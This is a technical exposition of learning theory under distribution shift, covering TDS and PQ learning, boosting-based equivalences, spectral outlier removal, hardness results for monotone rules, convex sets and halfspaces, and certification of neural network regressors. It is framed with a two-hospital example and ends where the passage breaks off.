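In the paper that introduced TDS learning, Klivans and colleagues showed that any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. B runs the PQ learner with accuracy ε/4 and measures the share of its fresh records that the selector refuses. If that share is above ε/3, the TDS learner rejects. Otherwise it accepts and returns h for all patients.

With ε = 12%, the PQ learner runs with an error parameter of 3%, and the limit on refusals is 4%. Because of sampling error, the true refusal rate might be as high as 8%. Even if h is wrong about all the refused patients, its total error is at most 8% + 3% = 11%, which is below ε, so acceptance is sound. If the two marginals are equal, the selector refuses at most 3% of B's patients, and with enough records the learner accepts.

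### From a verdict to single refusals

The converse is harder because a TDS learner's rejection doesn't include a reason or identify any patient. The 2026 proof begins with a learner that uses m unlabelled test records. If it nearly always accepts B's records, the selector can output "predict" for everyone. Suppose instead that it rejects them at least 2% of the time. Given fresh records from A, it must accept at least 99% of the time. The learner can therefore distinguish a batch of A's patients from a batch of B's, at least slightly.

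A *hybrid argument* turns this into a test for one patient. It starts with a batch of m patients from A and replaces them one at a time with patients from B. Once the proof fixes a suitable labelled training set and allows for estimation error, the probability of acceptance falls by at least 0.003 over the m swaps, so some swap must lower it by at least 0.003/m. The algorithm finds the position of such a swap and fixes suitable patients in the other m − 1 positions. To test a new patient, it puts them in the free position, runs the TDS learner on the batch and records whether the learner accepts.

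The result is a *weak distinguisher*. Its *advantage*, the difference between its acceptance rates for A's patients and B's, is at least 1/(1000m). For m = 1,000 this is one in a million, such as accepting 50.0001% of A's patients and 50% of B's. Confirming such a small difference takes on the order of a trillion patients. A learner that rejected B's batch almost every time would give a larger advantage, about one in a thousand.

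### Why ordinary boosting fails

*Boosting* combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. AdaBoost, the best-known method, gives more weight to examples earlier classifiers got wrong, then trains another classifier on the reweighted data. Here, each new weak distinguisher would have to come from running the TDS learner on reweighted versions of A's and B's distributions.

If the TDS learner accepts the reweighted data, it provides no new distinguisher, and its classifier is accurate only for the reweighted population. Suppose half of B's patients are referral cases, and AdaBoost has lowered their combined weight to 1% because the earlier distinguishers got them right. A classifier with 1% error on the reweighted data could misclassify every referral case, and so be wrong about half of B's patients.

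Klivans and colleagues avoid this by dividing the patients into regions without changing the weights inside a region. If the TDS learner accepts in a region, its classifier is accurate for B's actual patients there. If the error is at most ε in each region, it is also at most ε over all the regions.

### A walk through the branching program

To build the regions, they adapt martingale boosting, a 2005 method by Long and Servedio. As *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* describes it, the method constructs a branching program over weak classifiers, and its analysis uses elementary properties of random walks. The program is a triangular grid of nodes:

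```
level 1               o
                     / \
level 2             o   o
                   / \ / \
level 3           o   o   o
                 / \ / \ / \
level 4         o   o   o   o

          more like B   more like A
```

Every patient starts at the top. At each node, a weak distinguisher trained on the patients who reach that node sends them down to the left or right. A's patients are slightly more likely to go right, and B's to go left. After enough levels, these small biases add up and separate the two groups. Different paths can meet at the same node, so T levels need only about T²/2 nodes, whereas a tree whose paths never met would have 2^T paths.

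The TDS learner may accept at some nodes, and some nodes may get very few patients from one of the hospitals. The program stops there and turns the node into a region. The selector's decision depends on the type of region:

| Region | Decision | Why it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none of A's patients arrive | refuse | adds few refusals at A |
| Almost none of B's patients arrive | predict any label | adds few errors at B |
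| The TDS learner accepts | predict with its classifier | the classifier is accurate for B's patients there |
| Bottom level, left half | refuse | few of A's patients end there |
| Bottom level, right half | predict any label | few of B's patients end there |

Where the TDS learner accepts, the algorithm uses the majority vote described earlier, so the error bound there is 4ε. Adding up all the regions gives an error at B and a refusal rate at A of O(ε).

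### What the conversion costs

The number of levels is

T = C · m² · log(1/ε),

where C is a large constant that the paper leaves unspecified. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, even C = 1 gives 4.6 million levels and about 10 trillion nodes. With an advantage of only one in a million, the program needs far more levels. After T levels, the bias has moved a typical patient by about T/2,000,000 places, while chance alone moves them by about √T/2. The bias overtakes chance only after about a trillion levels.

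The finished selector also has to run the TDS learner at every node on a patient's path. If each run takes one second, one patient's path through 4.6 million levels takes 53 days. The distinguishers also make random choices, so the same patient could get a prediction on one run and a refusal on the next.

All these overheads are polynomial in m and 1/ε, so they don't affect which problems have efficient algorithms. Together with Kalai and Kanade's result, the theorem shows that TDS learning, PQ learning and reliable learning are equally hard up to polynomial factors when the learner must work for every training distribution. Known hardness results for reliable learning therefore also apply to TDS learning.

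### Where the equivalence stops

The theorem assumes noise-free labels. Suppose instead that one rule is wrong on a fraction η of patients at each hospital. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can then guarantee that the error rate at B and the refusal rate at A are both below √(η/8). For η = 0.1%, that limit is 1.1%. Here λ is at most 0.2%, so the slow TDS learner that computes the discrepancy guarantees an error of at most 0.4% + ε whenever it accepts. More computing time cannot remove this gap. A recent PQ learner by Chandrasekaran and colleagues has a similar trade-off. Refusing about a fraction 1/R of A's patients multiplies the training-error terms in its bound by R.

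The theorem also does not automatically apply when A's data are Gaussian. At each node, the algorithm runs the TDS learner on only the patients who reach that node. One region of a Gaussian population is not Gaussian, so a TDS learner that requires Gaussian training data has no guarantee there. Klivans and colleagues note that the conversion works for properties that carry over to every part of a population, such as having bounded measurements or no patients close to the true boundary. The reverse conversion, from PQ to TDS, leaves both marginals unchanged, so it works for Gaussian data too.

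In 2024, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* instead directly constructed efficient PQ learners for Gaussian training data by removing outliers from B's records.

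## How much harmless shift can a test accept?

A TDS learner has to accept only when the training and test marginals are equal, and Stavropoulos kept that condition in the November 2026 version of the definition. No two hospitals have equal marginals. So a learner could meet the definition and still reject every test set it receives in practice.

Moment matching can reject a test set over a single typing error. Suppose B has a million records with Gaussian measurements, and a misplaced decimal point turns one patient's value from 1 into 100. The average of x⁴ should be about 3, but this record alone adds 100⁴/1,000,000 = 100. The test rejects all million patients, although the record can change the error rate by at most one in a million.

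Two papers from June 2024 gave learners that accept more distribution shift. In one, the learner must accept whenever the test marginal is close to the training marginal. In the other, it must accept for a broad family of test marginals, including some far from the training marginal.

### Removing outliers

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan replaced moment matching with a weaker demand. For every polynomial p of degree at most k,

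average of p(x)² over B's records ≤ C × average of p(x)² under the training marginal,

where C is a constant. This is enough for the sandwiching proof, which needs the squared gap between two polynomials to stay small at B. If the gap can grow by a factor of C, the learner starts with sandwiching polynomials that are C times closer together.

The misplaced decimal point can still violate this requirement. For p(x) = x², it raises the average of p² from 3 to 103, a factor of 34, which is within a limit such as 200. For p(x) = x⁴, it raises the average of p² by a factor of about 100 million. The learner therefore removes outliers before it tests the remaining data.

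Suppose that 95% of B's patients follow the Gaussian and the other 5% all have x = 6. For p(x) = x³, the average of p² is about 2,350 at B and 15 at A, so it is about 156 times as large at B. If, for every cut-off, patients with p² above it were less than ten times as common at B as at A, then B's average would be less than ten times A's. So there must be a cut-off above which patients are at least ten times as common at B.

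Here the lowest such cut-off is |x| ≈ 2.8. The learner rejects every patient beyond it, which removes all the patients at 6 and only about 0.5% of the Gaussian ones. It then looks for another polynomial whose average is too high and stops when there is none.

With many measurements, the learner finds the worst polynomial from the top eigenvector of a matrix, so this method is called *spectral outlier removal*. The matrix has a row and a column for every monomial, which makes about 21 trillion entries for d = 100 and k = 4.

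The result is a selector that decides which patients to refuse. The theorem has a parameter α between 0 and 1, and gives two guarantees that hold together with high probability:

- For every polynomial p of degree at most k, the average of p² at B, counting refused patients as zero, is at most 200/α times its average at A.
- P_train[refuse] ≤ α · TV + ε/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two marginals.

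A smaller α means fewer refusals at A, but it allows larger polynomial averages at B, so the sandwiching polynomials must be closer together and usually need a higher degree. The guarantees hold even if all of B's patients are outliers. A similar 2018 method by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart assumed a limited share of outliers, and its bound on the averages grew with the degree.

### Accepting small shifts

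A *tolerant* TDS learner must accept whenever TV ≤ θ, for a tolerance θ chosen in advance. It does not have to measure TV, which would take exponential time with known methods. Goel's group use the selector with α = 1:

1. Run outlier removal on B's records.
2. Reject if the selector refuses more than about a fraction 2θ of B's patients.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial to A's labels and return its sign as the classifier for everyone, including the refused patients.

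If TV ≤ θ, the selector refuses at most about a fraction θ of A's patients, and therefore at most about 2θ of B's, so the learner accepts. If it accepts, the refused patients add at most about 2θ to the error, even if the classifier is wrong about all of them. The full bound is

test error ≤ O(λ) + 2θ + ε.

With noise-free labels, θ = 2% and ε = 1%, this gives a bound of 5%. Setting θ to a fixed fraction of ε gives a learner that tolerates shifts of order ε. With noisy labels, the bound is much weaker, because the constants in the proof multiply the training part of λ by more than 10,000.

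The learner must also accept some large shifts. Suppose B sees only patients whose first measurement is positive, but who otherwise resemble A's. The TV distance is then 0.5, and a moment test would reject because the average of x₁ is 0.80 instead of 0. But no kind of patient is more than twice as common at B as at A, and the theorem guarantees that the learner accepts whenever this is true.

### Refusing single patients efficiently

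The same selector can also be used to build PQ learners, which may refuse individual patients at B but only a small share η of those at A. Setting α = η/2 keeps the share refused at A below η, however large the shift. Every earlier PQ learner took time exponential in some power of d, even for halfspaces with Gaussian training data.

The table gives the running times of both kinds of learner, with η = ε for PQ learning. "Yes-or-no" again means the uniform distribution over all combinations of d answers.

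| Concept class | Training marginal | PQ learning | Tolerant TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halfspaces, noise-free | Gaussian | d^(O(log 1/ε)) | d^(O(log 1/ε)) |
| General halfspaces, any noise | Gaussian or yes-or-no | d^(Õ(1/ε⁴)) | d^(Õ(1/ε²)) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | Gaussian or yes-or-no | d^(Õ(m⁶/ε⁴)) | d^(Õ(m⁶/ε²)) |
| Decision trees of size s | yes-or-no | d^(O(log(s/ε))) | d^(O(log(s/ε))) |
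| Formulas of size s and depth t | yes-or-no | d^(√s · O(log(s/ε))^(5t/2)) | d^(√s · O(log(s/ε))^(5t/2)) |

Tolerance adds little to the TDS running times, which have the same form as those for moment matching. PQ learning is slower for noisy halfspaces because the small α requires sandwiching polynomials with a gap of about ε² instead of ε. At ε = 0.1, that raises the exponent from around 100 to around 10,000.

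For homogeneous halfspaces with noise-free labels, PQ learning takes polynomial time and needs no outlier removal. The selector rejects points in the disagreement region, where rules close to the learned one give conflicting labels. Since that region depends only on A's data, the learner needs no records from B.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues improved the filter in 2026. Theirs looks for polynomials that are unusually large among the patients whom the classifier labels +, or among those it labels -. Besides needing only L1 sandwiching, it replaces the large constants with a factor R > 1 that the user can choose. With λ_train and λ_test as the two parts of λ, and opt as the smallest training error in the class,

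test error ≤ λ_test + R · (λ_train + opt) + θ · R/(R − 1) + ε.

If λ_train, λ_test, opt and θ are all 1%, R = 2 gives a bound of 7% + ε. With noise-free labels, a large R brings the bound close to θ + ε, but the sandwiching polynomials must be R times closer together.

The 2026 filter also gives the first PQ learners for functions of a fixed number of halfspaces when the training marginal is any known isotropic log-concave distribution. For fixed ε, these learners run in time polynomial in d. However, Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that some of the faster TDS learners for special classes still have no tolerant version.

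### Outliers in the training data

Outlier removal also helps hospital A when its own data differ slightly from the distribution the learner assumes. In testable learning, a tester-learner may reject a population that is very nearly Gaussian. Goel's group gave the first efficient tolerant tester-learners, which accept whenever the inputs are within θ of the target distribution and guarantee an error of at most opt + 2θ + ε. For halfspaces, they run in time d^(Õ(1/ε⁴)).

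In the harsher problem of *nasty noise*, an adversary replaces a fraction η of A's labelled records with arbitrary ones. In general, no learner can guarantee an error below 2η on clean data. Outlier removal followed by polynomial regression achieves an error of 4η + ε for classes with L2-sandwiching polynomials.

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reaches 2η + ε and requires only ordinary approximating polynomials. Without a filter, a single corrupted record far from the origin can make even a good polynomial's average error arbitrarily large. For intersections of m halfspaces, the exponent of d changes from m⁶/ε⁴ to log m/ε⁸, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, the new exponent is smaller only for about five or more halfspaces.

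They also allow an adversary to add more records than A had. Suppose A has 1,000 clean records, an adversary adds 3,000, and the best rule in the class mislabels 40 of the 4,000. The learner's error on clean data is at most 40/1,000 + ε, or 4% + ε. This bound counts all 40 mistakes against the clean records because the learner can't identify which records are clean. For any non-trivial class, no learner can guarantee an error below half of that 4%.

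This result does need sandwiching polynomials. Learning monotone rules, which lack good ones, from such data takes a number of examples exponential in d.

The same filter gives tolerant tester-learners for functions of halfspaces under any fixed log-concave distribution. Reaching opt + ε in this setting had been an open problem, even for a single halfspace and without tolerance.

### Accepting a whole family

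Requiring a small TV is strict when records have many measurements. In the earlier two-dimensional example, doubling every patient's distance from the origin gave a TV of 0.47 and left the error unchanged. With d = 100, the same doubling still leaves the error unchanged if the true rule and the classifier are intersections of homogeneous halfspaces, but the two populations hardly overlap, so TV is almost 1. Outlier removal also refuses nearly everyone, because the average square of the polynomial ‖x‖² − 100 is 466 times as large at B as at A.

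Chandrasekaran and colleagues dealt with such shifts in their 2024 paper on discrepancy testing. A *universal* TDS learner must accept every test marginal in a chosen family, but its error guarantee still applies to any test marginal that it accepts. For intersections of halfspaces, the family contains all distributions that satisfy two conditions in every direction v of length one:

- the average of (v · x)⁴ is at most C;
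- the density of v · x is nowhere above C.

The first condition limits how many patients lie far out, and the second limits how many lie within a narrow strip. C is a constant fixed in advance. For a standard Gaussian, the two values are 3 and 0.40. Doubling every distance changes them to 48 and 0.20, so C = 50 would include that population.

The family also includes populations with several clusters or heavy tails. For example, suppose B's measurements are independent and follow Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The fourth moment is at most 25 in any direction, but the sixth is infinite, so no moment test of degree 6 could work. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that for some distributions in the family, nobody knows how to train a classifier efficiently under arbitrary label noise. Hospital B may therefore be able to certify A's classifier on a population where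 it could not have trained one itself.

The learner uses the boundary test described earlier, including its eigenvalue check. The two conditions on the family ensure that few patients lie near the classifier's hyperplanes and that the records are not too spread out, so the test accepts. A moment test checks many properties that the classifier does not depend on, so it rejects more often.

Universal learners require accurate training. They exist for balanced intersections of halfspaces and balanced convex sets that depend on m directions, with Gaussian training data and nearly noise-free labels. For convex sets, distributions in the family must also have bounded density on every subspace of up to m dimensions, and training time grows doubly exponentially in m²/ε. With m = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is about e^(2⁴⁰) steps, ignoring constants.

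### Which shifts does each learner accept?

The next table compares the two guarantees for balanced intersections of halfspaces, with d = 100, a tolerance of θ = 1% and C = 50.

| Change at B | Tolerant learner | Universal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of patients move to a distance of 100 in one direction | must accept | may reject |
| Only patients with a positive first measurement come | must accept | must accept |
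| Every patient is twice as far from the origin | rejects | must accept |
| The first measurement is missing and recorded as 0 for everyone | may reject | may reject |

The patients in the first row raise the fourth moment to about a million, far above C. The tolerant learner still accepts the test set because these patients can add at most 1% to the error. In the last row, TV is 1 and the density of x₁ is infinite at zero, so neither theorem guarantees acceptance, even if the true rule ignores x₁.

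As in two dimensions, the universal learner can also reject the test set when many patients lie close to a learned hyperplane but on the correct side. Tolerance prevents this rejection only if the extra patients are a small share of the population.

Goel's group left open whether one learner could combine the two ideas and accept any test marginal close to some member of a broad family. Such a learner could accept data from a heavy-tailed population with a few typing errors.

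## Which problems resist every efficient test?

For some concept classes, TDS learning needs more records than the hospitals could ever collect, so more computing power would not make it feasible. Klivans and colleagues prove this for monotone rules when A's records are uniform over all combinations of d yes-or-no answers, and for convex sets when A's measurements are Gaussian. If ε and δ are at most 0.1 and d is large enough, every TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training records or at least that many test records, even when the labels contain no noise.

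For d = 1,000, that is about a trillion records. Ordinary learners for both classes take time 2^(Õ(√d)) for fixed ε, and 2^(√d) is only about 3 billion at the same d.

### A hidden set of patients

Under a monotone rule, an extra yes never turns a + into a -. Suppose all of A's training records have the label -, and consider two possibilities for B:

- B's patients are uniform over all combinations, like A's, and the true rule is "always -". The marginals are equal, so the learner must accept and label almost everyone -.
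- B's patients are uniform over a hidden set of 2^(0.1d) random combinations. The true rule gives + to every patient who answers yes wherever some member of the hidden set does, and - to everyone else. This rule is monotone and gives all of B's patients a +, so the learner must reject or label at least 90% of them +.

The learner cannot tell these cases apart, because B's records look uniform as long as none repeats. For d = 1,000, the hidden set has 2^100 members, so the chance of a repeat among a trillion of B's records is at most about one in a million.

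A's labels do not help either. Under the second rule, one of A's patients gets a + only if, for at least one hidden member, the patient answers yes to every question that member answers yes to. For a given patient and member, the probability of this is (3/4)^1000. Even with a trillion patients and 2^100 members, the chance that at least one training label is + is below 10⁻⁸².

The constant 0.04 can be improved. At d = 100 it gives a bound of only 16 records, but choosing a better size for the hidden set in the same proof raises the bound to about 3,500.

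For convex sets, the hidden patients sit at the tips of spikes on a ball. In 1,000 dimensions, 99% of patients drawn from a Gaussian lie in a shell between 29.8 and 33.5 from the origin. The ball ends just inside this shell, and the hidden points are chosen at random within the shell. The smallest convex set containing the ball and the hidden points is the ball with one spike per point. The spikes stay separate because two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the line between two tips passes deep inside the ball. Nearly all of B's patients are at the tips of the spikes, which contain almost none of A's patients.

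Letting the learner abstain on individual patients, as PQ learning does, would not avoid these bounds, because a PQ learner for either class would yield a TDS learner for the same training distribution.

### Shift compared with noise

In testable learning, monotone rules are hard only when the labels may be noisy, because without noise A can check its error on held-out records. B has no such check. But for other classes, noise is the greater obstacle:

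| Class | A's inputs | Ordinary learning, any label noise | TDS learning, no label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halfspaces | Gaussian | about d^(1/ε²) | d^(O(log 1/ε)) |
| Parities | uniform yes-or-no | about 2^d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent | polynomial |
| Monotone rules | uniform yes-or-no | 2^(Õ(√d)) | at least 2^(0.04d) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | 2^(Õ(√d)) | at least 2^(0.04d) |

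So neither task is always harder than the other, though the evidence differs between the rows. The gap is proven for monotone rules and convex sets. For halfspaces, it relies on SQ lower bounds and cryptographic assumptions about noisy learning, and for parities, it relies on the common belief that noisy learning is hard.

For halfspaces and parities, correct labels in one region largely determine the labels elsewhere. But the labels of a monotone rule can change on a hidden set without affecting any record A is likely to see.

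### Arbitrary training distributions

The fast algorithms for halfspaces assume that A's inputs are Gaussian or similarly regular. Without this assumption, the discrepancy test still needs a manageable number of records, roughly proportional to d, but computing time is a problem.

Klivans and colleagues (2026) use the equivalence of TDS, PQ and reliable learning to prove the first hardness results for TDS learning of halfspaces under arbitrary training distributions. They show that this problem is at least as hard as ordinary, noise-free learning of an intersection of Ω(1/ε) halfspaces.

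An example shows where the 1/ε comes from. Suppose a treatment works for exactly the patients who meet all 20 conditions, each a halfspace. Label these patients + and the rest -, and suppose half of all patients are -. No condition excludes a + patient, and every - patient fails at least one, so some condition excludes at least a twentieth of the - patients, or 2.5% of all patients.

A reliable learner with ε = 1% must do nearly as well as that condition, so it must find a region whose - patients make up at least 1.5% of the whole population and whose + patients make up at most 1%. Predicting - in this region and + everywhere else is correct for at least 50.5% of patients. Boosting can turn this slight advantage over guessing into an accurate classifier, because the reliable learner works for every reweighted distribution that boosting produces.

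This argument requires fewer than 1/(4ε) conditions, which allows 24 at ε = 0.01 but only two at ε = 0.1. The hardness result therefore applies to learners that must stay fast as ε shrinks.

The same reasoning applies to DNF formulas, which are an "or" of several "ands". In a formula with s "ands", at least one covers at least 1/s of the + patients and none of the - patients. A reliable learner for conjunctions (single "ands") can therefore be turned into an ordinary learner for DNF formulas. By the equivalence, TDS learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas.

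This result also applies to halfspaces with a *margin*, meaning that no patient lies very close to the hyperplane. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the conjunction "yes to questions 1, 2 and 3" is the halfspace x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.5. The sum is always a whole number, so it is always at least 0.5 from the threshold. A margin makes ordinary learning of a halfspace easy, but TDS learning remains hard.

### What the hardness claims assume

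Nobody has proved that learning DNF formulas or intersections of halfspaces is hard for every algorithm. Some of the evidence for intersections relies on the assumption that certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even to approximate. Under this assumption, *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2024) shows that learning takes more than polynomial time once the number of halfspaces grows faster than log log d.

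Tiegel also proves a bound without this assumption, but only for SQ algorithms. To learn k halfspaces, these algorithms need either exponentially many queries or averages accurate to d^(−Ω(k)). For √d halfspaces with small integer weights, *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) cites an older SQ bound of 2^(Ω̃(√d)).

Earlier proofs that DNF formulas are hard to learn assumed, for example, that random logic formulas are hard to refute or that certain simple pseudorandom generators exist. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) instead assumes that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard, as much of modern cryptography does. The LWE problem is to distinguish noisy linear equations in a secret vector from random ones. If this takes more than 2^(O(n^β)) time for n unknowns and some fixed β between 1/2 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm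 learns polynomial-size DNF formulas under every distribution. By the equivalence, the same assumption rules out polynomial-time TDS learning of conjunctions, and therefore of halfspaces with a margin.

Vardi proves a similar result for decision trees with at most d leaves. A TDS learner must also succeed when nothing has shifted, so this limit applies to it too. The best ordinary learner for these trees takes time d^(O(log d)). Under the stronger assumption that LWE takes exponential time, no learner can reduce that exponent by more than a factor of about (log log d)².

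### Two halfspaces

There is little evidence that intersections of two halfspaces are hard to learn, beyond the lack of a fast algorithm. *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no known superpolynomial SQ lower bound for any constant number of halfspaces, nor any other known hardness result that applies whatever form the learner's output takes. Even with a margin γ, the best general algorithm it cites takes time d^(O(log 1/γ)).

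The main obstacle is that a patient labeled "−" fails at least one condition, but the label does not reveal which. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, March 2026) gave the first algorithm that takes less than exponential time in d for every distribution. It runs in time 2^(√d), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The algorithm guesses a random direction and looks only at patients far out along it. With a lucky guess, nearly all of them meet the first condition, or nearly all fail it. If they meet it, their labels depend only on the second condition, which the algorithm can learn as a single halfspace. If they fail it, nearly all of them are labeled −. Each guess succeeds with probability about 2^(−√d), again ignoring logarithmic factors, which explains the running time. Klivans and colleagues still call the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm an open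 question in their 2026 paper.

### Asking for labels in advance

The same paper shows that halfspaces become efficiently learnable under every training distribution if the learner may make membership queries, in which it requests the label of any point it chooses. The learner must make all its queries before it sees B's records, and must then meet the PQ conditions. The usual conversion turns it into a TDS learner.

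Queries barely help in testable learning, where the answers may be pure noise, but in this setting the labels are noise-free, so all the answers must be consistent with a single halfspace.

The algorithm first makes the halfspace homogeneous by adding an extra coordinate, equal to 1, to every record. It then repeats four steps:

1. Apply a *Forster transform* to A's remaining records. This is a linear map, followed by rescaling every record to length one, that spreads the records evenly: in every direction v, the average of (v · x)² is close to 1/d.
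2. Request labels for random Gaussian points, multiply each point by its label and average the results. The average points approximately along w, the normal of the true hyperplane after the transform.
3. Predict for every patient far enough from the estimated hyperplane that the remaining error in w cannot change the label.
4. Set those patients aside and continue with the rest, until fewer than a fraction ε/2 of A's records remain.

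Without the transform, all patients might lie so close to the true hyperplane that no reasonable estimate of w could determine their labels. After the transform, the average of (w · x)² is at least 1/(2d), or 0.005 for d = 100. No value exceeds 1, so at least 0.25% of patients must be 0.05 or more from the hyperplane. If the estimate of w is within 0.017 of the truth, the algorithm can safely label every patient who appears to be at least 0.033 away, which includes all the patients who are truly 0.05 or more away.

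The transform does not exist when too many records lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The algorithm then works inside that subspace, which contains more than its proportional share of the records. Either way, each round settles at least a fraction 1/(4d) of the remaining records. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, about 1,200 rounds are enough.

To label one of B's patients, the algorithm goes through the rounds in order and uses the first prediction it finds. If no round gives a prediction, it declines to label the patient. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it gives is correct, whatever B's distribution is.

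The algorithm can query points where A has no patients. In the earlier example with d = 100 and a threshold of 10, no realistic sample from A contained a +. To query a point z with extra coordinate c, the algorithm requests the label of z/c and reverses it if c is negative. When c is close to zero, z/c is far from the origin. If A's data are Gaussian, about 3% of the points requested in the first round lie beyond the threshold and get a +.

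An earlier lower bound shows that learners whose predictions must always be correct need exponentially many queries if those queries stay within a bounded distance of the origin. The new algorithm can query points at any distance, so A would have to label invented patients, some with impossible measurements. With the paper's constants, the algorithm would need more than a trillion queries for d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

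## What can be certified for neural networks?

Every rule certified so far assigns one of two labels, and the proofs depend on the shape of the boundary between them. Hospitals often use neural networks instead, and many of these output a number. A *neural network* computes its output in layers. Each *neuron* in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the measurements and applies a fixed function to it, the *activation*. Later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before, and the last step is a weighted sum. Layers between the input and the output are *hidden*. Two common activations are

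- the *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1;
- the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and then rises in a straight line.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first TDS learners for neural networks. A poster by Chandrasekaran and colleagues gives the example of a model trained to predict collision risk for self-driving cars in a big city and then used in the suburbs. At the two hospitals, the number to predict could be how many days a patient will stay.

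### Errors measured in days

Predicting a number is called *regression*. The paper measures error by the root mean squared loss,

loss of h = √(average of (y − h(x))²),

where y is the true number. The loss has the same unit as y, and it gives large errors a lot of weight. If h is ten days off for 1% of patients and exactly right for the rest, its loss is one day.

Let opt be the smallest training loss of any network in the class, and let λ be the smallest sum of training loss and test loss that a single network achieves. As before, the learner must accept when the two marginals are equal. Whenever it accepts, it guarantees

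test loss of h ≤ opt + λ + ε.

If some network has a loss of one day at each hospital, the bound is at most three days plus ε. The labels may contain any kind of noise, and B's patients may have any distribution.

The assumptions about A's patients are milder than in classification. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that all earlier TDS learners needed A's inputs to have light tails and not to bunch up in narrow strips. A halfspace changes its label abruptly at the boundary, so a tiny error in the boundary's position matters if many patients lie near it. The networks in the paper are *Lipschitz*, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. Bunching therefore does no harm, and A's inputs only need to have light tails.

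### A rare patient with an enormous label

One patient in a million hardly affects a classifier's error rate, but in regression that patient can ruin the guarantee.

Suppose each patient has one measurement x, and the class contains the rules y = wx with w between −1 and 1. All of A's patients have x = 0 and y = 0. B's patients are the same, except that one in a million has x = 1,000. Two cases are possible:

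- That patient has y = 1,000, and the true rule is y = x.
- That patient has y = 0, and the true rule is y = 0.

In each case, some rule is perfect at both hospitals, so opt and λ are zero. A sample of 10,000 records from B has a 99% chance of containing nothing unusual, and the learner then has to accept, as it would if the marginals were equal. Whatever h predicts at x = 1,000, it is off by at least 500 in one of the cases, so its loss in that case is at least √(500²/1,000,000) = 0.5.

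More records do not help, because the patient could be 100 times rarer and the measurement ten times larger, and the loss would be the same. The paper uses this construction to prove that some assumption about B's labels is necessary, even if the average of y² is known to be bounded.

The simplest assumption is that all labels lie between −M and M. The learner then *clips* its predictions, replacing any value outside this range with the nearer limit. It is also enough to bound the average of some function of the label y that grows faster than y². For example, if the average of y⁴ is at most 3, clipping the labels at M = 17 changes the loss by at most 0.1. B has to take such a bound on trust, but it is often easy to justify. For example, B can use M = 60 if no patient stays longer than 60 days.

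### One polynomial, close at every point of a ball

Moment matching for classifiers relied on sandwiching polynomials, which lie above and below the rule everywhere and are close to each other on average. For networks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use *uniform approximation*. This requires a single polynomial p with

|p(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x within distance R of the origin.

The inequality holds at every point of the ball, so it holds for all of B's patients there, however they are distributed. Outside the ball, p may be far from f. According to the paper, no direct relationship between the two kinds of approximation is known. Uniform approximation has the advantage that mathematicians have long known how to construct it for Lipschitz functions.

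For a ReLU with R = 1, a good quadratic approximation is

p(x) = x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16.

The quadratic x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16 is within 1/16 of max(0, x) for every x between −1 and 1, but it gives about 55 instead of 10 at x = 10, and about 45 instead of 0 at x = −10. Keeping the error below ε on a ball of larger radius R requires a higher degree. For a ReLU, the degree grows like R/ε because of the kink at zero. The sigmoid has no kink, so a degree of order R log(R/ε) is enough.

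The learner must therefore certify that few of B's patients lie outside the ball. A network whose first layer has k neurons depends on x only through k directions, so only the distance r from the origin within those directions matters. The learner doesn't know the directions, but r^(2t) is a polynomial in the measurements for any choice of them. If B's moments match A's up to degree 2t, the moment bound used for halfspaces applies here too:

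P_test[r > R] ≤ (average of r^(2t) over B's records) / R^(2t).

For a single direction with Gaussian moments, R = 6 and 2t = 12, the bound is about five in a million. Two clipped predictions can differ by up to 2M, so a share q of patients outside the ball can add 2M√q to the loss. With M = 60 days, even five in a million could add a quarter of a day.

The rest of the algorithm is the moment matching described earlier, except that the learner clips the fitted polynomial instead of taking its sign.

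One difficulty is new. The fit to A's labels uses unclipped polynomials, whose values outside the ball can be enormous. A polynomial of degree ℓ can grow like the ℓth power of the distance, and ℓ itself has to grow slightly faster than R. A's patients must become rare even faster than that. The proof works if, for some γ > 0 and some constant C, every direction w satisfies

P_train[|w · x| > s] ≤ e^(−C s^(1+γ)).

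Such distributions are *strictly subexponential*. The Gaussian qualifies, with γ = 1. An exponential tail is excluded because it has γ = 0, and γ must be positive. As γ approaches zero, the exponent in the running time grows without bound.

### Features built from both hospitals' records

If all of A's records lie in a ball of known radius, there are no tails to control, and a much faster test exists. The obstacle is again the number of monomials, which is 47 trillion for 100 measurements and degree 10.

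A *kernel* avoids writing them down. For a single hidden layer of Lipschitz neurons, the paper uses

K(x, z) = 1 + (x · z) + (x · z)² + ... + (x · z)^ℓ.

This equals the inner product of two long lists, one for patient x and one for patient z, that contain all products of up to ℓ measurements. Computing it takes 100 multiplications for x · z and a few more for the powers. Deeper sigmoid networks use a kernel built from several such sums, one inside another. The algorithm then has five steps:

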